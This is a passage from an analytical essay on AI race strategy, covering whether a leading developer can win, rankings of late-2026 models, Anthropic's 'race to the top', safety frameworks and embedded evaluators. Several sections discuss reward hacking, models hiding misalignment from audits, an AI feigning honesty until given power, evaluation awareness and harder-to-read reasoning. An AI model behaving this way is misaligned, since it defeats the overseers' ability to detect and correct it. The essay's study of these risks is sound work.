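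A rival can imitate the leader's model without stealing it, by paying for access, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. The leader could prevent it by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue. Former employees can also take ideas with them, and a government that expects to fall permanently behind might sabotage or bomb a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their points is conclusive, and the leader might block some of these routes, particularly if its AI is good at finding security holes. But it has to block all of them, because a rival needs only one to work.

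### Doubts that anyone can win

Alexander thinks talk of an AI race makes sense only if takeoff is fast. No country came to rule the others by getting electricity or computers first, and all developed countries now have both. He distinguishes nuclear weapons, which a country either has or doesn't have, from stealth bombers. When the United States invented the stealth bomber, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes. He expects AI to be like the bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could catch up by stealing the technology. He thinks a fast takeoff would create a real race, but that the winner would almost certainly lose control of its AI.

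This leaves out the cases in between. If research runs ten times as fast, a country two years behind might be missing twenty years' worth of progress, and planes built twenty years apart can be very unequal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for this by imagining a ladder of capability levels on which no single step has to bring domination. A developer at level 30 might have little power over one at level 29 but be able to overwhelm one at level 15. On this view, a small lead isn't decisive but could become so if it grew. They think a lead is hard to grow, partly because advancing the frontier may take more resources than catching up with it.

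Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also expected a slow takeoff to leave several powerful parties, since competitors would have time to catch up and a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI. They weren't sure whether this would be good overall, but they saw an advantage in the world depending less on any single AI behaving well.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, was a doctoral student at Berkeley when AI Impacts recorded its *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He said he would be surprised if, in a slow takeoff, a developer could "knowably" expect a decisive advantage from building some technology faster than its opponent. He expected the balance of power to shift continuously, with no moment at which anyone could say they had won. He would also have been surprised if the first human-level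 AI brought anything close to a decisive advantage, though he thought AI perhaps a thousand times more capable might.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, dispute Shah's expectation, elsewhere in the interview, that AI systems will fail in smaller ways first and developers will learn from those failures. They reply that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so people should prepare for the worst case. That is a good reason to worry that a rival might gain a decisive advantage, but it doesn't help a developer justify racing, because the developer would be accepting extra risk now for an advantage it can't count on. Shah's doubt about a decisive advantage concerns what the developer can know when it chooses to race, so it would stand even if somebody eventually gained one by surprise.

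Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also argue that racing increases several catastrophic risks, model this uncertainty as a simple game between two states. They first assign a value of 4 to beating a rival that does not race and 3 to restraint by both sides. Because victory may not bring domination, they then lower its value to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order depends on how much they subtract. If they had lowered the value to 3.5, racing would still have been the better choice against a rival that holds back. The argument therefore weakens the case for racing but doesn't settle it without an independent way to judge how likely domination is.

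### Who is ahead in late 2026

Public rankings show a close contest. The research firm Artificial Analysis scores AI models on an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Google took first place with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 points in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

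OpenAI then gained five points with GPT-6.2 Astra and moved into second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). First place had changed hands twice in about three weeks, and the three companies' best models were within four points of each other.

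The order is less clear than even this suggests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but calls it bad at software engineering. Cost matters too, because a developer with cheaper AI can run more of it. Fable 5.2 costs about $27 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, roughly four times as much as Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

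Google's recovery shows how quickly a large company can catch up. It had gone more than seven months without releasing a new model above its cheaper Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google drew level with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. Google's new model scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, its previous model above the Flash class. Four weeks later, Google was in first place. Unreleased models may make the real leads larger or smaller, but a public lead is not durable if one release can erase it.

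Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October Artificial Analysis ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best of them, although its developer had not yet released it for download. It scored 46, 12 points below the leader. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index. Some of the increase may come from the change of test, since the new version relies more on private questions and answers that developers can't train on. Google gained 23 points in a little over seven months, or about three points a month. At that rate, a 12-point gap would take around four months to close, though this is a rough estimate because Google made its gain on the older version of the index.

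Whether such gaps will grow depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and for whom. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

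At twice the earlier pace, a four-month lead is worth eight months of earlier progress, far less than the forty months in the tenfold case. Anthropic's rivals also seem to be speeding up. METR's central measurement, based on benchmark scores, is 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Taken literally, the difference would give Anthropic an extra six months of progress at the earlier pace every year. But METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Google also briefly took first place, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic steadily pulling away.

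Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. Kokotajlo's model relies on this kind of hoarding, although it doesn't show how much hoarding helps. Even people with inside access can disagree about what they see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival without that access would find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic's lead was becoming decisive, and might have to guess when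 deciding how fast to go.

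## Building in order to change what other developers do

A developer that can't count on winning may still be able to change how its rivals build AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives this as the reason he helped found the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices AI developers make, and that a company that chose well could reduce the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. He calls this a race to the top, in which competition pushes developers to adopt a rival's safer practices. He says he doesn't mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

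Influence of this kind could matter more than the careful developer's own safety. In the earlier example with six developers, replacing one careless developer with a careful one reduced the total risk only from 88 percent to 85. If the careful developer also persuaded the other five to adopt measures that cut each one's risk from 30 percent to 20, the total would fall to about 71 percent. If only three of the five adopted them, it would fall to about 77 percent.

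In his July 2025 conversation with Wiblin, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described three ways a frontier company might do this. It can make safety measures cheap enough for others to use. It can attract recruits by being responsible, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too. And it can inform the world about what powerful models do. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and Dario Amodei runs the company, so the two main advocates of this strategy both have a large financial stake in it.

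### Safety measures cheap enough to copy

Rival developers will copy a safety measure only if it works on their systems and adds little expense or delay. Karnofsky compares developing such a measure to making solar power competitive, which took years of funded research before the result could sell on its own merits. He wants Anthropic to take an idea that sounds good, find the many ways it breaks, and fix those problems so that other companies can use it without falling behind.

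One of Karnofsky's examples concerns reward hacking, where a model games its task, such as by writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of working them out. Developers can tell the model during training that gaming the task is fine, then tell it the opposite in real use. They hope this keeps the model from learning to cheat against its instructions. Karnofsky says this apparently works to some extent, and it takes little more than a few lines of text. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into helping with things like biological weapons, took far more effort because the company had to get them working and then make them cheap.

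The safety technique that has spread furthest is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, introduced it in 2017, and it is now standard for chatbots. It also makes models much more useful, so rivals had a commercial reason to adopt it. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people consider it a commercial innovation rather than a safety measure. Its success is therefore weak evidence that companies would adopt a technique that only prevents rare disasters. They would probably do so only if the safety tax were close to zero or they faced pressure from somewhere else.

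The company that develops the measure has to put more resources into it than its imitators do. Karnofsky thinks a talent advantage can make up the difference. He says many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted to work on safety, so the extra work on safety helps attract the staff who make it possible. A few years earlier, he had doubted that any company could manage this, and he is not sure it will last. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might force Anthropic to spend nearly everything on keeping up, Karnofsky called it "a very strong possibility".

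### Recruits and customers who reward care

Amodei's main example of the race to the top is recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he writes that many came because it was known for some responsible practice X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He thinks people underestimate effects like this because they are implicit and decentralised, like Adam Smith's invisible hand.

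For this to work, companies must be short of good researchers, enough of those researchers must care about safety, and rivals must be able to adopt the practice without giving up something they value more. Companies certainly compete hard for researchers. The evidence for the other two conditions is mostly Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practice or the companies in his example.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea, but he points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite whatever Anthropic cares about. The rival may then get a false impression of how much recruits care. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a company that adopts a practice because of a false impression could drop it after discovering the mistake.

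Some companies may not respond at all. Wiblin pointed to xAI, which kept hiring despite wide press coverage after an update led its chatbot Grok to identify itself as Hitler. Karnofsky replied with an analogy from farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Once some had agreed, many others followed, and he guesses that about half or more of the pledges held. The pledges worked because they cost the companies little and helped animals more than trivially. He expects AI companies to be better at ignoring protests than the food companies were, and accepts that some will lag.

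There is less evidence about customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon. This shows a public stand can win users for a while. *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, observes that customers also complain when a model is untrustworthy, and that companies then hurry to fix it. But customers can tell that a model is lying to them much more easily than they can tell whether its developer has protected it from theft, so a race driven by customers would probably improve the visible parts of safety most.

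### Rules that governments can adopt

Governments find it easier to require something that companies already do. Karnofsky makes this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a forum post about Anthropic's safety framework, whose latest revision he led. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what protections it will add if it finds them. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a practice would hold the industry back. If a company follows the practice and stays at the frontier, that is good evidence that the practice wouldn't hold others back.

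Laws have followed the companies' example. Anthropic (2026) notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, agree that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. But in February 2026 Karnofsky did not think any government had come close to requiring either specific, ambitious protections or a pause under certain conditions.

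Trying out safety practices that governments might later require has limits of its own, in addition to the political ones. If governments mostly require what companies already do, and companies mostly do what is cheap, then the practices that become law will tend to be cheap ones. A careful developer could help make the law stricter only by first adopting an expensive practice itself.

People can design such rules without building frontier AI. Karnofsky developed the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. But a company had to try the idea to find out what it involved. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that immediately after Anthropic adopted its framework, the security team said it needed more staff to meet the new commitments, and it got them. The framework also led many departments to cooperate on the filters against weapons misuse. An outside group could have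 recommended the extra staff and the cooperation, but it would have had trouble showing that a busy company could carry out those recommendations.

### Evidence and money

A developer can give the public evidence about its models even if no rival follows its example. This can reduce the risk only if the evidence is clear enough to change minds and people believe a company that has products to sell.

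Anthropic hoped that when a model reached one of the danger thresholds in its framework, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. The company concedes that the thresholds mostly failed to produce this agreement. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether it is, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

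Anthropic uses outside evaluators to make its statements more believable. It can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company instead gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. It requires that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Access to strong models is also valuable for research, which is a separate reason to build such models.

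Revenue is the least distinctive benefit, since any profitable company could fund safety research. In 2023 Karnofsky suggested that a "successful, careful AI lab" could make a lot of money and spend much of it on alignment and on developing safety standards. People worried about AI could also gain experience and credibility there, which they might later use in government or at other companies. The money helps only if the company doesn't need it all for the next model. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

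### What has spread since 2023

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of one company's practice spreading to others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Eleven companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the 2026 revision of Anthropic's framework by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund.

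Anthropic says its safety framework encouraged OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt their own. It probably did, but Karnofsky and METR had also been promoting frameworks to companies in 2023, so OpenAI and DeepMind may partly have been responding to the same proposal that Anthropic had accepted. At a government-hosted summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its own that month. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that this was 17 months after Anthropic's and says that, if this is a race to the top, it is not a very fast one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced over half of the existing frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Imitation explains OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks better than it explains the later ones, and where the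 law now requires a framework, having one is no longer evidence of imitation.

It is even harder to tell who copied whom with safety techniques. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, and says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, but any company whose models contain a lot of knowledge about biology has the same problem, and a filter is a fairly obvious solution. OpenAI has published a model spec, which describes how its models should behave when instructions conflict, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude. Each company had to decide how its models should behave, so both would probably have written something similar even if they had never read each other's work.

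Other practices have hardly spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on how they govern risk, and gives Anthropic 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Amazon 21. It tentatively explains that good methods of governance exist but companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of analysing the risks may not exist yet. Competition could in principle get companies to adopt the existing methods, but only research can produce the missing ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies kept their voluntary commitments best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. This is roughly what one would expect if companies compete for reputation, since the public can see markings on content, while security is expensive and mostly invisible.

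Even when companies adopt the same practice, they may copy it only superficially. A company could publish a framework that looks like Anthropic's but commits it to very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the frameworks have a lot in common but differ in where they set the danger thresholds, how often the company tests its models, and whether it would delete a dangerous model or merely stop developing it.

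The clearest recent example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and within days, on 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI began its programme on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it, but judges that it falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

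OpenAI said the programme kept a promise it had made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It didn't mention Altman's more demanding pledge. A government agreement can spread a practice to more companies but set an easier standard than a rival company did.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, is one of the four evaluators. In September, it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. Its pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Apollo might therefore be unable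 to tell whether the models can act against users.

People know this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how a removal affects its conclusions. This is the best reply to the worry about superficial imitation, because critics have something to work with when a weak copy's flaws are disclosed. Karnofsky makes the same argument about the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every few months. Nothing forces a company to write a good report, but readers can compare it with other companies' reports, and the pressure on companies will depend on how concerned the public is. Anthropic's evaluators also work under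 limits, as its redactions from METR's assessment showed.

Other companies can also copy a company's retreat. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Karnofsky doubts much would be lost, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would have paused for long on its own. The revision also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match any rival that has clearly better protections, if it can do so at a similar cost. That promise is more useful for a race to the top, because it would let another company set the standard.

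### How far behind a developer could stay

Amodei admits that his strategy has "a real tension". A race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is behind, though less well.

The leader has more influence partly because many researchers want to work on the strongest models. When a company falls behind, rivals can also blame its safety practices, and lawmakers may believe them. Karnofsky also wants careful companies in front because his hope of containing other developers' dangerous systems depends on it. He told 80,000 Hours that if the irresponsible companies were not behind, "then we do have a problem".

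The drawback is that every strong release gives other developers something to catch up with. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which pushes its rivals to do both. He points out that Amodei himself admits a company could race to the top from second place.

The history of the frameworks supports him. When Anthropic published the first one, in September 2023, OpenAI had the strongest public model, GPT-4, but it still published its own framework within three months. Whether rivals adopt a technique should not depend much on who is ahead either, since they can test a published filter or training method on their own models.

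Recruiting is more sensitive to delay, because candidates have to see the company as a serious alternative to the leaders. First-hand evidence probably suffers most. A company six months behind would discover a dangerous ability after the leader had already built it, and perhaps released it. If AI speeds up AI research, more will happen in those six months. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology was already too slow to keep up with Anthropic's own models, and it would have been even less useful if rivals had been six months further ahead.

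A developer could probably keep most of its influence if it stayed one release behind the leaders, but not if it fell several behind. Because the leading companies are so close in late 2026, being one release behind means a delay of weeks or a few months. Keeping influence is therefore a good reason for a careful developer to stay close to the front, but a much weaker reason to take the lead.

Karnofsky's 2023 version of the plan was similar. He thought a careful lab could make large profits without releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had already released, and so add little to the race. Anthropic now releases models that lead the field. Deliberately staying second is also difficult. A company doesn't know what its rivals will release next month, so to be sure of staying close, it has to train models that might be the best. It could hold such a model back until a rival caught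 up, but it would lose sales while it waited, and rivals that suspected it had a stronger model might hurry anyway.

### A lobby against slowing down

A careful developer may end up opposing the policies that would reduce the risk most. It needs investors and talented staff, and both are hard to attract if it says too loudly that nobody should continue until they can show that their AI is safe. That would give it a reason to support rules that let development continue and resist rules that stop it. Lawmakers might also take its opposition more seriously than a careless company's because of its reputation for caution. In remarks to Axios relayed by Atlas Daily, Tegmark accuses AI companies of stalling regulation for years and so creating the race that they now say leaves them no choice.

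Karnofsky replies that a rule that slows every company down needn't hurt any company's position relative to the others, and that large companies in other industries have often backed such rules. Anthropic has done some of this. Amodei campaigned in 2025 against an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace their rules, and his November essay proposes legislation to limit how fast AI may improve itself. But Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to push for strong rules than its own reasoning required. They argued that if, as the company said, it couldn't be much safer than its rivals and stay competitive, it should have been pressing harder for laws that bound them all.

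Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic therefore lobbies for a slower pace and against a halt. Someone who thinks a slower pace would be enough can count Anthropic as an ally, but it is an unusually credible opponent for anyone who thinks only a halt would do.

### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify racing to superintelligence for the sake of a race to the top. If Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, then getting everyone to adopt them isn't worth speeding up the race to superintelligence. He grants that developers can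 make the risks much worse by being careless, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

The complaint is fair. Amodei gives good reasons to think that developers' choices affect the risk. For example, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. But the best available choices might still leave the risk large. Amodei says he believes that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, without giving readers a reason to agree.

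However, a person can support this strategy without sharing his optimism. Karnofsky gives humanity's handling of AI a score close to 0 out of 10, and says that nobody has really worked out how to make these systems safe. He thinks the risk can't be made low without government regulation. He still supports building frontier models, because he thinks each improvement in what companies do reduces the risk somewhat. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless the world adopts far better safety measures than anyone is on track for.

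That view is the real point of disagreement. The example of six developers, with invented numbers, shows why. If each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and better practices reduce it to 3, the total risk falls from 26 percent to 17, which might well be worth some extra speed. But if each has a 95 percent chance and better practices reduce it to 90, catastrophe remains all but certain, and the careful developer mainly makes it come sooner.

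## Building now in order to learn from weaker systems and avoid a sudden jump

Someone who doubts that a careful developer can win the race or reform its rivals may still want that developer to build now. People may learn how to align stronger systems by studying weaker ones, in which case somebody has to build the weaker ones early enough to learn from them. And if the world pauses development, enough computing power and better methods may accumulate to cause a sudden jump when development resumes.

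OpenAI gave both reasons in its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that many people at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly.

### How much continuity the plan needs

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capability won't jump much as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. A single step from the chatbots of 2025 to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete would violate this assumption, and DeepMind thinks its researchers would then very likely have missed some major problem.

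If capability rises gradually with scale, a developer can test its safety methods on each new generation and find the mistakes that appear only as systems become more capable. It can also plan for the next few increases in scale and leave later ones until they are closer. But progress could still be fast in calendar time. DeepMind thinks it plausible that automated AI research will keep accelerating further research and leave people very little time to react, so its safety work may also have to rely more on AI.

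AI progress has already sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text after the first stage of training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

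Capability scores can rise with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two models had nearly equal pretraining losses, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, accounts for much of the difference. So a developer that relies on continuity has to keep testing finished models, because a smooth curve for one measure may not show a gain in the other.

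Neither acceleration contradicts DeepMind's assumption, because research effort was rising too, but faster progress leaves less time to study each model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, so a six-month safety project can now span two or three model generations.

### Trial and error

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, describes how a developer might use this kind of continuity to align an early AGI, meaning a model about as capable as a human expert in at least some important fields. The developer trains the model to be helpful and honest, and audits it several times during training with many different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Monitoring continues after release, and if it turns up a serious warning sign, the developer looks for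 the cause again.

The plan depends on two guesses, that the warnings will stop after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model which no longer sets off warnings is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic gives a modest example of early success. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed it.

The second guess depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Suppose that the audits catch 99 percent of misaligned models, never reject an aligned one, and that each attempt is independent of the last:

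| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The same audits are excellent in the first case and no better than a coin toss in the last. A developer doesn't know which case it is in, but the number of models that have failed is a clue. It should be much more worried if a model passes after forty rejections than if one passes after a single rejection.

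Real attempts aren't independent, which makes things worse. Each time the developer changes the training to get rid of a warning, the change may select for a model that avoids the warning without being aligned. Anthropic thinks a full set of excellent, varied audits might withstand thousands of attempts, but a handful could be too many for only two or three audits. The essay also predicts that the method will stop working on systems that reason much better than people, because they might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of. It expresses the hope that early AGIs will be doing much of the safety research by then.

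### A few months with a great many researchers

Karnofsky has a similar hope. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months with AI at roughly human level could yield thousands or even millions of person-years of work on alignment, risk measurement, ways to enforce agreements between developers that don't trust each other, and software that detects dangerous AI much as an antivirus program detects a virus. The AIs wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned. Plenty of people with bad values still do useful work, because they can't take over the world and do better by following the rules.

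Doing a thousand person-years of work in three months would take 4,000 AI researchers working at human speed. Doing a million person-years would take four million, or 400,000 working ten times as fast. These researchers would need computing power that the developer could otherwise use to build the next model, so the estimate describes what a developer could do if it chose safety over speed for those months. Adding workers also can't speed up some of the work, such as getting every other developer to understand a new finding and act on it.

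Karnofsky's best evidence for such a period is that AI has taken longer than some people expected to pass through the human range. He recalls charts, one of them in a talk by Bostrom, that put a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein so close together that AI would pass all three almost at once. He thinks AI reached the village idiot's level around 2023, with GPT-4. By July 2025, people had already had more than two years to work with it. But if AI is now speeding up AI research, it may pass through the rest of the range much faster.

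### When extra time became useful

Whether to build or wait depends on what people could do with the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says models now offer endless insight into what can go wrong, and another year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

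His argument supports building AI only until the systems are worth studying. After that, it favours slowing down, because the developer already has systems to learn from and too little time to study them. Someone who accepted the argument in 2023 can't simply repeat it in 2026 as a reason to build the next model at full speed.

He also measures the value of time in 2023 mostly by what alignment researchers could have done with it, though elsewhere in the essay he counts public debate as a benefit of slowing down now. People could have used time in 2023 to debate, improve security and write laws, even if they could have learned little from the models. But they might not have bothered before the models were good enough to alarm them.

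### Problems that training hides

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that developers would train their systems to conceal problems, so the danger might never look much more obvious than it did then. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to reward answers whose faults people can't see. Competition makes this worse. When Facebook users complained that the news feed was designed to get clicks, the company had a reason to change it. It had much less reason to fix a fault that users didn't notice, or that they blamed on something else. In his view, developers will keep adjusting their systems until the problems are no longer visible, and will have no commercial reason to go further.

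One argument for building now is that people would notice slightly misaligned systems if they used them every day, and that small catastrophes would persuade more people that misalignment is a real problem. Rohin Shah gave Kokotajlo a hypothetical example of such an accident. A company uses a language model to take restaurant orders. Customers discover that the model will give them a free meal if they tell it a sad story, and the company loses millions of dollars. After a few months, its engineers find that the model learned in training to value tips a hundred times as much as other money, and that it gives away meals because customers who feel guilty about a free meal tip well. Safety researchers then use the case to explain how a system can become more capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

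Such an accident would teach people a lot, but only because the model didn't try to hide what it was doing. Kokotajlo worried that AIs would be either clever enough to conceal their aims or too stupid to have the problem. He also asked whether a company might release a dangerous model because it expected gradual progress and had seen no accident yet. Shah thought this quite likely, and said he would probably make the company's argument himself. If he was wrong about a particular model, his belief in gradual progress would have made its release easier to justify.

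Karnofsky also takes the possibility of concealment seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing and be as helpful and honest as possible until people had put it in charge of almost everything. He said this puts people who worry about alignment in an almost impossible position.

Developers can reduce the risk that a model hides bad behaviour from them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends monitoring a model during training but warns against using the monitor's verdicts to train it, since the model might learn to conceal bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The checks in Anthropic's "bumpers" essay include methods that look inside the model, which should be harder to fool than a customer. The essay also proposes that researchers who know every audit deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it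 past them. If the model passes, the audits are inadequate. Catching it is weaker evidence that they work, because a model can be misaligned in many ways the researchers didn't try.

The evidence from recent models is hard to interpret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and calls it preliminary. A Chinese account of his essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the scores of four recent Claude models in automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Scores improved with each larger model, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This could mean that alignment gets easier as models get stronger, but Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better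 when they recognise a test.

Some of the conditions that made hiding difficult are also weakening. Anthropic's essay assumed that models couldn't do much reasoning without writing it down. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that its models can do more without written reasoning as their pretraining loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan replies that the models developers use as monitors will improve too.

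Wentworth's objection therefore limits the learning argument without defeating it. Developers can learn from weaker systems about faults those systems don't hide, and about how well audits detect concealment that researchers have created on purpose. But they can't learn from weaker systems whether a stronger model that passes every audit is concealing something in a way nobody has tried.

### Building the strongest model, or only having access to it

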